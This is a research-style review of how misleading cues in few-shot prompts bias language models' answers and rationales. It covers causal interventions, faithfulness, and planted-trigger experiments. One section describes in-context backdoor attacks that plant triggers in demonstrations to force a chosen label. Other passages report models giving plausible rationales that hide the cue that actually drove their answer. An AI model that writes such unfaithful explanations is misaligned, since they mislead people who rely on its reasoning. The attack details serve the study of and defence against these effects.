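# Misleading cues in few-shot prompts: how they bias language models' answers and rationales, and how causal interventions detect and correct the bias

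## What misleading cues in a few-shot prompt are

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers can adapt it to a new task by training it further, which changes its weights, the numbers that training sets. They can also leave the weights unchanged and put a few worked examples in the prompt, followed by the new case. Researchers call this method in-context learning, and the prompt a few-shot prompt. Each worked example, or demonstration, has an input, a label, and sometimes a rationale, which is reasoning text that connects the input to the label. When the demonstrations include rationales, the model will usually write its own rationale, also called a chain of thought, before it answers.

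A few examples rarely specify a task completely, and they may share an accidental feature. A misleading cue is a feature of the prompt that suggests an answer without being a reason for it, such as a recurring word or the position of the correct option in a list. The model may rely on the cue and may give quite different, plausible-looking reasons in its rationale.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, write in-context learning as a conditional probability. For a prompt P of labelled examples, a new input x and an answer y of T tokens:

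p(y | P, x) = ∏ p(yₜ | P, x, y₍<ₜ₎), for t = 1 to T

Each token of the answer depends on everything to its left. The formula has no separate terms for the parts of the prompt that define the task and the parts included by accident.

### One prompt, two rules

Take a prompt that asks whether film reviews are positive or negative and gives four demonstrations:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| "A warm, funny story with a superb cast. Tuesday" | positive |
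| "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat." | negative |
| "I would happily see it again. Tuesday" | positive |
| "Two hours I will never get back." | negative |

Every positive review happens to end with the word "Tuesday", which has nothing to do with the quality of a film. The four examples therefore fit two rules. Under the first, the label follows the opinion in the review. Under the second, a review is positive if it ends with "Tuesday" and negative otherwise. Both rules label all four examples correctly, so the examples cannot settle which one the model will use. Most new reviews cannot settle it either:

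| Test review | Label by opinion | Label by last word |
|---|---|---|
| "A delight from start to finish. Tuesday" | positive | positive |
| "A tedious, noisy mess." | negative | negative |
| "A tedious, noisy mess. Tuesday" | negative | positive |
| "A delight from start to finish." | positive | negative |

Only the last two rows separate the rules, and the fourth misses one kind of cue-following. A model could treat a final "Tuesday" as a sign of praise and otherwise go by the opinion, in which case it would get the fourth review right and the third wrong. A negative review with the cue attached detects both this model and one that goes by the cue alone. For this reason, Tang and colleagues attached the cue to test items whose true label differed from the one it accompanied in the prompt. The GPT-2 and OPT models they tried, all small by current standards, lost accuracy. A collection of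 such items is an anti-cue test set. Models also misread reviews for other reasons, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of cue-following. The natural comparison is between answers to the same review with and without the word, over many such pairs.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) calls examples like these "underspecified", meaning that two features predict the labels equally well. The GPT-3 models it tested had clear preferences among features, for instance for sentiment over punctuation. So when a prompt fits two rules, the model's choice between them is not random.

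The link between "Tuesday" and "positive" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the examples but not in the task. If the link shifts the model's answer, that shift is a contextual bias. A prompt can contain a spurious correlation without causing much bias in the model's answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), for example, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini answered medical questions after three demonstrations in which the correct option was always in position B. When the correct answer to the new question was in another position, the models chose B at most 2% of the time, and their accuracy did not fall.

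*ABCD* (2026) reports the opposite extreme. Its questions are nonsense, so knowledge cannot help and guessing scores 25%. Every model scored about 25% when the correct options were in random places. When their positions followed a regular pattern and the prompt included five demonstrations, some recent models consistently scored 95%. The results likely differ because the medical questions gave the models something better to go by, while the nonsense questions offered only the cue. The effect also varies by model. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that five demonstrations from a public collection made DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models favour certain option positions more strongly, but had only a marginal effect on DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.2.

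### Two sources of bias

Some of a language model's biases come from the prompt, and others are already present before it reads the prompt. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), uses this distinction to classify shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The model picks up acquired shortcuts from the demonstrations. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences it already has, whatever the demonstrations contain. The survey traces the first kind mainly to skewed demonstrations and the second to training, both the initial pretraining on large amounts of text and later instruction tuning.

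The "Tuesday" rule is the simplest kind of acquired shortcut, a link between a word and a label. The survey lists subtler ones. If every demonstration that mentions a city is negative and every one that mentions a country is positive, a model may apply the pattern to cities that aren't in the demonstrations. A model can also link a writing style to a label.

The survey illustrates the instinctive kind with a sentence in which Bill Gates goes to Microsoft Building 99. He is a visitor in that sentence, but a model may still answer "founder" because it learned to link Gates and Microsoft that way in pretraining. (Relation bias, discussed later, is a preference of this kind for certain relations between entities.) Frequency in the training text can have a similar effect. The survey cites a test in which GPT-4 decoded simple letter-shift ciphers at least half the time for the three most common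 shifts and less than 3% of the time for all others. GPT-4 is an old model, but training still produces such habits. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes models that link sentence structure with subject area because the two occurred together in their training data. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because it could not confirm that those models trained on the data in question.

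The two kinds can be hard to distinguish. A model may favor option B because the answer to every demonstration was B, or because it favors that position in the list regardless of the demonstrations. Balancing the answers in the demonstrations usually shows which kind it is, since an acquired shortcut should then disappear and an instinctive one should remain. Song and colleagues add that instinctive shortcuts may make acquired ones easier to learn.

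The two sources can also conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested small models on demonstrations with swapped sentiment labels, so good reviews were labeled "negative". On two review datasets, 51.6% and 52.6% of the models' answers matched the swapped labels. These rates are close to the 50% expected by chance with two labels, so neither the examples nor the ordinary meaning of the words clearly had the stronger effect.

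*ICLR* (2025) examines a model's internal activity during such a conflict, using a prompt that defines new neighbours for the days of the week. The familiar weekly cycle stayed in the two main directions of variation in that activity, and the new arrangement appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model still performed well on the new arrangement. A long run of examples can therefore outweigh a pretraining association without removing it.

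### A causal graph of prompt, rationale and answer

To say that a cue caused an answer, or that a rationale did, researchers borrow the vocabulary of causal inference. A structural causal model is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows point from influence to effect. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a function of a variable's parents in the graph, together with an independent noise term, fixes its value. Li, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Relation Extraction via Supervised Rationale Verification and Feedback*, use five variables that suit few-shot prompts well:

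- X, the input, here the new review
- I, the demonstrations in the prompt
- B, the bias, an association that is active while the model works on X
- R, the rationale
- Y, the answer

The arrow X → R means that the review shapes the rationale. The path X → B → R means that the review activates an association, which then influences the rationale. Li and colleagues were considering associations from pretraining, so their bias path starts at X. A shortcut learned from the demonstrations, such as "Tuesday", needs an additional arrow, I → B. The demonstrations also shape the rationale directly (I → R), if only by setting its format. The rationale and the association both affect the answer (R → Y and B → Y). X and I may also affect Y directly, since the whole prompt is still in the model's context when it writes the answer.

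In the chain X → R → Y, the rationale is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. Readers commonly assume that rationales work this way. In the fork R ← B → Y, the bias is a confounder, a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Suppose the model reads "A tedious, noisy mess. Tuesday", writes that the reviewer is teasing the film with affection, and then answers "positive". The rationale and the answer would agree whether the rationale produced the answer or the association with "Tuesday" produced both.

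Observation, which means recording what the model writes without fixing any variable, cannot distinguish these cases. Intervention, written do(·), means setting a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and recording the effect. Rewriting the demonstrations is do(I = i). For do(R = r), an experimenter replaces the model's rationale with a chosen one and lets the model write only the answer. This removes every arrow into R, including the one from B.

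With the prompt held fixed, the difference between the two comes down to one term:

P(Y | R = r) = Σ_b P(Y | r, b) · P(b | r)

P(Y | do(R = r)) = Σ_b P(Y | r, b) · P(b)

In the first line, the rationale r is evidence about the bias, so the sum weights each state of the bias by its probability given r. In the second line, the experimenter chose r, so r is not evidence about the bias.

As an invented example, suppose the model is run many times on the "tedious" review and the bias takes hold in half of the runs. When it does, the model writes a praising rationale with probability 0.9 and answers "positive" with probability 0.9. When it does not, both probabilities are 0.1. Suppose also that the rationale has no influence on the answer. Among the runs with a praising rationale, 82% still end in "positive", because the bias had taken hold in 90% of them. If the experimenter inserts the praising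 rationale into every run, the figure is 50%, the same as across all the original runs, so the confounder accounts for the entire difference.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, set out the same problem for systems that collect demonstrations by keeping every rationale that led to a correct answer. They compare two models:

- Faithful: the input produces the rationale and the rationale produces the answer, so P(X, R, Y) = P(X) · P(R | X) · P(Y | R).
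- Post-hoc: the input settles the answer and the model composes a rationale to fit, so P(X, R, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) · P(R | X, Y).

By the chain rule of probability, the post-hoc model can reproduce any distribution that the faithful model generates. Ye and colleagues call this observational equivalence, and it means that recorded runs cannot prove the faithful model correct, however many there are. The faithful model cannot reproduce every distribution in return, because it requires the answer to be independent of the input once the rationale is known. Data that violate this would count against it. Intervening on the rationale separates the two models, because the answer then follows P(Y | r) in the faithful model and P(Y | X) in the post-hoc one. "Post-hoc" here means that the language model had in effect settled on the answer before it began to write, even though the rationale comes first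 on the page.

Experiments on older models found both patterns. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) intervened separately on the instruction and on the rationale. On addition problems, GPT-3.5 was right 78.2% of the time with its own rationales. Accuracy was 76.8% when they replaced the rationales with perfect worked solutions and 76.4% when they corrupted the digits, and neither change was significant. When they kept the rationale but added a sentence to the instruction suggesting a wrong total, accuracy fell to 22.8%. But on school word problems, perfect rationales raised the same model's accuracy from 74.2% to 100%, and corrupted ones lowered it to 1.8%.

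Bao and colleagues used such tests to sort 24 pairs of model and task. In four pairs, the instruction affected the answer only through the rationale. In five, the instruction affected both the rationale and the answer, but the rationale did not affect the answer. In ten, the instruction affected both, and the rationale also affected the answer. In the other five, neither the instruction nor the rationale had a detectable effect on the answer. These models date from 2023, but Ye and colleagues illustrate post-hoc rationales with the later Llama-3-8B.

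### Correct, valid and faithful

A rationale can be good in three ways that are easy to confuse. Its answer may be correct, which anyone with the right label can check. Its reasoning may be valid, meaning the steps are sound and support the answer, which a careful reader can check. It may also be faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produced the answer, but readers can't determine this from the text alone.

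Suppose a model reads "I laughed throughout and want a sequel. Tuesday" and answers "positive". Suppose also that the answer changes to "negative" when the experimenter deletes "Tuesday", so that the word is known to have made the difference. Three rationales could accompany the same answer:

| Rationale | Answer correct | Reasoning valid | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The reviewer laughed and wants a sequel, which shows approval." | yes | yes | no |
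| "The review ends with 'Tuesday', like the other positive ones." | yes | no | yes |
| "The review mentions a sequel, and only good films get sequels." | yes | no | no |

Most people would prefer to read the first rationale, but it leaves out the cue. The second accurately describes how the model reached its answer, although it is a poor argument about what the reviewer thought of the film.

In practice, models also give correct answers after invalid rationales. In Bao and colleagues' addition experiments, more than 60% of GPT-3.5's faulty rationales still led to the right total, as did 74% of GPT-4's. A filter that keeps every rationale with a correct answer would have kept these faulty ones.

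In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and note that either can occur without the other. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that also separates faithfulness from giving a correct argument for the task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns against another use of the word. Work on hallucination often calls an output faithful when it agrees with the user's input, regardless of how the model reached that output.

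Measuring faithfulness remains difficult. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, so their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. They also disagree partly because they define faithfulness differently. Ye and colleagues count a rationale as faithful if it mediates the inference and has a causal effect on the answer. A stricter definition requires the rationale to reflect what produced the answer. On the path B → R → Y, the association with "Tuesday" slants the rationale towards praise, and the rationale then determines the answer. An intervention on R would find a strong effect, but the rationale would be unfaithful by the stricter definition because it leaves out "Tuesday".

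## Experiments that plant a cue in the examples

A direct way to find out whether a model follows a cue is to put one in the prompt on purpose. Tang and colleagues did this with film reviews, product reviews and social media posts, and later studies have kept the main features of their design:

1. Choose a trigger that has no bearing on the task, such as a word, a symbol or a neutral sentence, and a target label, such as "positive".
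2. Insert the trigger into demonstrations that have the target label. All the labels stay correct.
3. Insert the same trigger into test items whose true label is different. These items form the anti-cue test set.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on this set with its accuracy when neither the prompt nor the test items contain the trigger.

The main experiments used four demonstrations, with the trigger at the end of each text. Few-shot accuracy varies a lot from prompt to prompt, so Tang and colleagues ranked candidate prompts on separate validation data and averaged their results over the ten best. The triggers were the sentence "This is a shortcut." and a common word, which they give as "water" in one place and "movie" in another. "Movie" would be a worse trigger because it already appears in film reviews.

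### Two results and their controls

The table shows two cases from Tang and colleagues. MR and SST2 are both collections of film reviews.

| Demonstrations | Test reviews | GPT2-large on MR, word trigger | OPT-13B on SST2, sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 63.46% | 96.03% |
| with trigger | clean | 65.99% | 92.47% |
| clean | with trigger | changes by less than 4 points | changes by less than 4 points |
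| with trigger | with trigger | 22.01% | 62.31% |

GPT2-large scored 22.01%, so it gave the target label to 78% of the reviews in the anti-cue set. This accuracy is far below the roughly 50% expected if the trigger had merely confused the model, which suggests a systematic bias toward the wrong label. OPT-13B started with much higher accuracy and lost 33.72 points. It still labeled most of the reviews correctly, but its error rate rose from about 4% to about 38%.

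The two middle rows are controls, and each rules out a different explanation for the fall in accuracy. The second row tests whether the trigger spoiled the demonstrations, for instance by making them harder to learn from. If it did, accuracy should also drop on ordinary reviews. The third row tests whether the trigger changed the meaning of the test reviews, as it would if the model took "This is a shortcut." for a criticism of the film. If it did, accuracy should drop even when the demonstrations are clean.

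Both changes had much smaller effects than the fall in the last row. Tang and colleagues report that every difference in the prompt-only control was below 5 points. Their table shows one exception, a rise of 6.44 points for GPT2-large on SST2, but a rise does not support the rival explanation. The large losses appeared only when the trigger was in both the demonstrations and the test reviews, as expected if the models had linked it to the label. Because both changes were interventions, the result also supports a causal claim.

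The prompt-only control could miss a general bias toward the target label. It measures accuracy over all the test reviews, whereas the anti-cue set contains only reviews without the target label. If the altered demonstrations made a model favor the target label whether or not the test review contained the trigger, the model would gain accuracy on the half of the ordinary reviews with that label and lose it on the other half, so its total accuracy might hardly change.

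In the worst case, every error in the prompt-only control fell on reviews without the target label. If half of the ordinary reviews have each label, OPT-13B would then have classified about 85% of those reviews correctly without the trigger, against 62% with it, so a general preference for the target label cannot explain most of the fall. The corresponding figures for GPT2-large are 32% and 22%. Its score is more striking than OPT-13B's, but it is weaker evidence that the model responded to the trigger in the test review.

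### What makes a planted cue stronger

The trigger's position matters a great deal. Tang and colleagues saw the largest losses when it came at the end of the text and the smallest when it came at a random point. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, found the same with a similar design. They added the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." to some of the negative demonstrations and then to positive test reviews, and measured how often the model labeled those reviews negative. OPT-6.7B did so 99.78% of the time with the sentence at the end, 36.19% with it at the beginning and 19.80% with it at random positions. A fixed position probably makes the pattern easier to learn, and language models also tend to give more weight to text near the end of the prompt.

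Tang and colleagues found that repeating a trigger word up to eight times lowered accuracy further. Letters, symbols, common words and rare words had similar effects on most models, while a whole sentence usually did more harm than a single word. Accuracy on the anti-cue set also fell noticeably when the trigger was a writing style, such as that of Shakespeare or the Bible. Style is a more realistic cue than an inserted word such as "water", because someone who collects positive examples from one website and negative ones from another could introduce a difference in style without noticing.

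Tang and colleagues sorted prompts into good, medium and bad by their accuracy on ordinary validation data, and the trigger misled the models in all three groups. This makes sense, because following the trigger does not lower a model's accuracy on reviews without it. Changing the template, for example from "Review" and "Sentiment" to "Input" and "Prediction", made little difference.

Tang and colleagues compared prompts with two, four, six and eight demonstrations and found that the losses generally shrank as the number grew. Three of the four OPT models did worst with two demonstrations, and OPT-13B did worst with four.

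Tang and colleagues' oddest finding is that, in prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in just one of them lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four. They take this as a sign that models are remarkably good at spotting shortcuts. That could explain why a single example is enough to lower accuracy, but not why one does more harm than four.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. Their success rate rose quickly as they added triggered demonstrations and stayed above 90% with more than four. The safer conclusion is that one example can be enough to mislead a model. The evidence does not support a rule that rarer triggers work better.

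### The dispute over model size

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in the prompt, a pattern they call inverse scaling. Song and colleagues repeat the claim in their survey. Drawing on earlier work, they suggest that because larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from demonstrations, they may also be better at learning accidental ones.

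The reason is plausible, but the numerical evidence for the claim is mixed. The next table gives the losses in percentage points. The two middle columns are averages over the three review datasets. The last column is from a different task, extracting the name of a film's director from a text.

| Model | Reviews, word trigger | Reviews, sentence trigger | Director names, word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
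| GPT2-base | 1.0 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| GPT2-large | 33.7 | 50.2 | 44.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 9.9 | 29.7 | 15.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 6.1 | 34.4 | 13.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.8 | 31.0 | 6.8 |
| OPT-13B | 20.2 | 33.2 | 6.6 |

Tang and colleagues base their claim about model size partly on the contrast between the two GPT-2 models, which is poor evidence for it. GPT2-base scored between 50% and 52% on ordinary reviews, no better than guessing. A model that has not picked up the task from the demonstrations may not pick up the trigger either, so its small loss with the word trigger doesn't show that it is robust to cues. The sentence trigger did affect it, cutting its accuracy on product reviews from 52.38% to 9.86%.

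GPT2-large had the largest loss in every column, although it is smaller than any of the OPT models. Within the OPT family, the word trigger clearly hurt the 13-billion-parameter model more than the other three, which fits the claim. But the average loss with the sentence trigger was about 30 to 34 points at every size.

In the extraction task, the trend among the OPT models is reversed. Tang and colleagues put markers, such as "##" on both sides, around the director's name in the demonstrations and around an actor's name in the test text. A model that followed the markers would return the actor instead of the director. With a word trigger, the loss fell from 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model to 6.6 for the largest. A second extraction task, on flight departure dates, shows no steady trend. Tang and colleagues nevertheless report inverse scaling in both extraction and classification.

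Zhao and colleagues tested a much wider range of model sizes. On SST2, their trigger sentence succeeded 98.68% of the time on OPT-1.3B, 85.15% on OPT-30B and 98.24% on OPT-66B. In the Falcon family, the rate fell from 96.15% at 7 billion parameters to 93.51% at 40 billion and 86.58% at 180 billion. These rates are so close to 100% that any increase with size would be hard to see, but there is no sign that small models are safe.

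Zhao and colleagues also report far higher rates than the earlier experiments. Their sentence misled OPT-13B on 93.18% of the test reviews, while "This is a shortcut." produced errors on about 38%. The experiments used different sentences and probably different numbers of demonstrations containing the trigger. Such choices can evidently change the result more than a tenfold difference in model size.

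Researchers have also looked at size when the cue comes from somewhere other than the demonstrations, and their results point in several directions:

- *Irrelevant instructions.* *Spurious Prompts* (2026) used a search to find unrelated prompts that steer a model towards certain outputs, such as even numbers. The effect was clearest in the Qwen family and appeared to grow with the capacity of the model, though a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave mixed results on some tasks.
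- *Retrieved documents.* In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025), Qwen2.5 models generally became more robust to irrelevant features of the text as they grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At 72 billion, robustness declined significantly for most types of feature.
- *Fine-tuning data.* *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) trained Llama models on data with built-in shortcuts. Llama2-13b was less robust than Llama2-7b to a shortcut based on style in one set of reviews, and the newer Llama3-8b was more susceptible than Llama2-7b to some of the subtler shortcuts.
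- *Post-training data.* *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same examples of good responses. All three had learned accidental correlations from the data. The smallest was the most consistent in following them, but there was no obvious trend.

Larger models are therefore not always more susceptible, but across these studies, size alone does not remove the problem.

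### Finding the trigger by masking words

Unlike researchers who plant a cue, someone with an ordinary prompt doesn't know what the trigger is, so Tang and colleagues also tried a method for finding it. They adapted LIME, an older technique that explains a prediction by removing parts of the input and observing how the output changes. Their method hides one word of the demonstrations at a time, reruns the model and records how its performance changes. A word gets a high importance score if hiding it changes performance a lot.

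In the "Tuesday" example from the previous section, one would hide "Tuesday" in a positive demonstration and ask the model again about "A tedious, noisy mess. Tuesday". If the correct answer, "negative", becomes more probable, the word was biasing the model towards the wrong label. Hiding "superb" would probably not have that effect. Tang and colleagues found that trigger words received high scores on the anti-cue test set, and they suggest that such methods could help detect shortcuts. They sometimes call the scores "attention", but the method measures the effect of removing a word, not the model's internal attention weights.

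The trial is encouraging, but it was an easy test because the experimenters used reviews in which the trigger conflicted with the true label, making it stand out. In ordinary reviews, a cue may never conflict with the meaning of the text. Masking single words is also poorly suited to cues that spread over a whole text, such as Shakespearean style. The method needs at least one additional run for every word it tests, so long prompts can require many runs.

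### Planted cues in newer models

GPT-2 and OPT are now of historical interest. Most later work with planted triggers comes from computer security, where researchers call the method a backdoor attack. The attacker puts a trigger in the demonstrations, and the model then behaves normally on most inputs but gives the answer the attacker wants when an input contains the trigger. Zhao and colleagues present their experiments this way. In one variant, they left the reviews unchanged and used a different wording of the prompt template as the trigger. This change alone made Falcon-180B give the target label in 80.76% of cases.

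Studies of defenses have extended these attacks to somewhat newer models. *ICLShield* (2025) includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and proposes that an attack's success has an upper limit that depends on the "concept preference ratio". *Critical-CoT* (2026) uses two open models from 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, and puts the planted pattern in the rationale. For arithmetic problems, the corrupted demonstrations include an extra reasoning step that multiplies the right answer by a random number, whereas the demonstrations used by Tang and colleagues contained no errors. The extra step also gives the model more to detect, and *Critical-CoT* measures how often the model identifies it as malicious.

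The most extreme recent results come from the demonstrations' labels, with no trigger in the inputs. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on prompts in which every demonstration had the same label. Accuracy fell to 12% or less, and to zero in a task with four classes. The gaps ranged from 64 to 100 percentage points across 12 combinations of task and model, and persisted at 8 billion parameters.

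The rule "always give this label" fits every demonstration in these prompts, which could explain the model's answers. A second experiment in *In-Context Fixation* is harder to explain this way. Its demonstrations had varied nonsense labels such as "foo", "bar" and "vex", which do not favor any real answer. The model still put 42% to 67% of its probability on the nonsense labels and less than 0.2% on the word "dog". The paper's explanation is that a model largely retrieves its answer from the set of labels it has just seen. An analysis of intermediate layers in Llama-3.2-1B fits this account, suggesting that the model first encodes the meaning of the input and that the demonstrated labels then override it.

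Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, specifically to classify new items from examples in the prompt. With the conventional training method, these models were susceptible to spurious features in the examples, as general-purpose language models are.

The full design puts a trigger in the text of correctly labeled demonstrations and uses an anti-cue test set. No published experiment appears to have repeated it on current frontier models. The closest studies are those of answer position in the previous section, which found effects ranging from almost none to very large.

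*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports how Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and three OpenAI reasoning models, all since replaced by newer models, predicted students' grades from data that included spurious features. Without examples, the Claude models and o3 did worse in most setups as they reasoned for longer. Few-shot examples removed this decline for the Claude models and o3, but not for the smaller o3-mini. The examples contained no planted cue, so the experiment cannot show how these models would respond to one, but it does show that examples can also steer a model away from a misleading feature.

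### Cues that nobody planted

A planted trigger is arbitrary by design, which makes the results easier to interpret but the prompts unlike most ordinary ones. Natural cues often have associations that the model learned in training. *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studthe effect of one such cue on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to say that it does when the sentences share many words. For example, every word of "The lawyers supported the manager" appears in "The judges supported the manager and the lawyers", but the first sentence does not follow from the second.

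With no demonstrations, ChatGPT's accuracy was 26.27 points lower on pairs where the second sentence did not follow than on pairs where it did. With 16 demonstrations, the difference was 15.87 points. Sun and colleagues infer that the model had learned the shortcut before it saw any examples, probably during instruction tuning or training on human feedback, and they use this to argue against blaming the demonstrations.

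Tang and colleagues tested the trigger with clean demonstrations and found that it had little effect by itself, so the objection does not undermine their result. It does limit how far the result extends, because with a natural cue the demonstrations may only strengthen a bias the model already has or fail to remove it.

Natural cues are also less regular than the triggers planted in these experiments, which never appear with the wrong label in the prompt. A natural feature might appear with the same label in most examples but not all. Work on training data suggests that such imperfect cues can still cause errors. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in a small fraction of the reviews used to train a sentiment classifier. When 80% of the reviews with a given name had the same label, accuracy dropped by 4 points on reviews where the name suggested the wrong label. Comparable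 measurements for demonstrations would be useful, because a model given only four examples cannot average over thousands.

Researchers do not know how often real prompts contain a misleading cue. Song and colleagues note that most studies assume the shortcut is known in advance, but counting misleading cues would require a way to find ones that nobody has identified. *UNMASK* (2026) takes a step toward this for text classification. It prompts a model to find surface patterns that recur across a set of examples and are not essential to the task. Each pattern must be specific enough to check for in any new example, so that researchers can test it afterwards.

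A simple calculation suggests that accidental patterns are common in short prompts. Suppose a prompt has two positive and two negative demonstrations, and each has some feature with probability 1/2, independently of its label. The feature matches the labels perfectly if it appears in both positive examples and neither negative one, or the reverse. These are two of the 16 possible arrangements, so the chance of a perfect match is 1/8. With eight demonstrations, it is 2/256, or 1/128. Among 100 independent features like this, about 12 would match the labels in the shorter prompt and fewer than one in the longer. Real features overlap, many are rarer, and a model will ignore most of them.

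## Ordinary examples that fit more than one rule

A prompt can be ambiguous without a planted trigger. If someone takes positive reviews from a film website and negative reviews from a restaurant website, the labels fit two rules, one based on opinion and one based on topic. Either feature could be the point of the task, unlike a stray "Tuesday". The misleading feature is the one the user doesn't intend, and the examples don't show which one that is.

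In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues built prompts of this kind from public datasets to test which rule language models follow.

### Sentiment or topic

In the leading example, positive film reviews have the label "1" and negative restaurant reviews have the label "0". The test items are positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. For a positive restaurant review, a model that uses sentiment will answer "1", while a model that uses topic will answer "0". The labels are digits because words such as "positive" would reveal the intended rule.

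More generally, let h₁ and h₂ be two features that each assign 0 or 1 to a text x. In every demonstration the label is y = h₁(x) = h₂(x), and in every test item h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). If f(x) is the model's answer, its accuracy on a feature h is the share of test items on which it agrees with h:

accuracy on h = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)], summed over the N test items

With only two labels, each answer agrees with exactly one of the features, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. A score near 50% could mean that the model has no clear preference or that it is guessing, and the measure cannot distinguish the two.

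Each prompt had 16 demonstrations in random order, eight with each label. Si and colleagues averaged results over three sets of demonstrations and 1,200 test items, and used calibration (discussed later) to correct for a general tendency to predict one label. They ran the experiments in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3: Davinci, which was only pretrained, and Text-Davinci-002, which was also instruction-tuned. The table shows how often each model followed the feature that the dataset was designed to test.

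| Standard feature | Competing feature | Davinci | Text-Davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| sentiment | film or restaurant | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| whether one sentence follows from another | genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| whether one sentence follows from another | shared words | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| answer to a yes/no question | first word of the question | 39.8% | 79.7% |
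| toxicity of a comment | race mentioned | 53.0% | 50.9% |

On pairs of sentences, Davinci usually followed the shallower feature, while Text-Davinci-002 usually followed the standard one. Instruction tuning may explain this difference, since it could have included similar tasks, but the two models also had different pretraining data.

For toxic comments, Si and colleagues report no clear preference, which is true of the social attributes they tested, such as race and religion. But when toxicity conflicted with comment length or the presence of words in capitals, Davinci's predictions followed length 63.4% of the time and capitals 67.6% of the time.

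### Attempts to change the preference

A user who wants the less favoured rule has to communicate this somehow. Si and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, one at a time:

- Label words: replace "1" and "0" with words that suggest the intended feature, such as "short" and "long".
- Instruction: describe the intended rule at the start of the prompt.
- Explanation: add a fixed sentence to each demonstration, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1." The model then writes a similar sentence before its own answer.
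- Disambiguating examples: replace half of the demonstrations with ones in which only the intended feature matches the label.

The next table shows the average effect when the aim was to make the models follow the competing feature. Changes are in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Davinci | Text-Davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
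| explanation | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| disambiguating examples | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions helped only the model that had learned to follow them. Telling Davinci to classify reviews by source increased how often it classified them by sentiment, from 56.1% to 77.6% of the time.

The averages don't show how much the results varied between features. In the ambiguous prompt, Text-Davinci-002 followed topic over sentiment only 7.6% of the time. With suitable label words, an instruction or disambiguating examples, it did so about 99% of the time. The same changes hardly worked for punctuation. Even when half of the demonstrations had labels that contradicted their sentiment, the model followed punctuation only 2% of the time. The explanations were the most effective change, but they raised the figure only to 49.5%.

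So a strong preference can survive evidence against it in the prompt. But a failed attempt to change a preference does not always mean that it was strong, because the model may be unable to recognise the intended feature. Si and colleagues suggest this for shared words, a feature that Text-Davinci-002 followed no more than 52% of the time under any of the changes. In another case the prompt may be at fault, because their published list of explanations for toxic comments has the same sentence for both labels of the capitals feature. If the actual prompts had this error, it would explain why the explanations left the model at 52% on capitals but raised it to 96.4% on length.

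### Selecting examples for accuracy

Developers often use automatic methods, designed for accuracy, to pick a prompt's examples from a labelled pool. In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined how these methods affect gender and race bias, using sentences that express anger, fear, joy or sadness. They filled templates with pronouns and first names associated with different groups, producing sentences such as "She feels happy", and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the results into more natural text. The correct label doesn't depend on the person's gender or race, so a model that treats groups differently is using a feature it should ignore.

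Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the model's answer, and s₁ and s₂ two groups. Guo and colleagues used three measures:

- AvgGF, the difference in overall accuracy: |P(Ŷ = Y | s₁) − P(Ŷ = Y | s₂)|
- MaxTG, the largest difference in how often the model recognises a given emotion: max over y of |P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, s₁) − P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, s₂)|
- MaxFG, the largest difference in how often it mistakes one emotion for another: max over y and ŷ ≠ y of |P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, s₁) − P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, s₂)|

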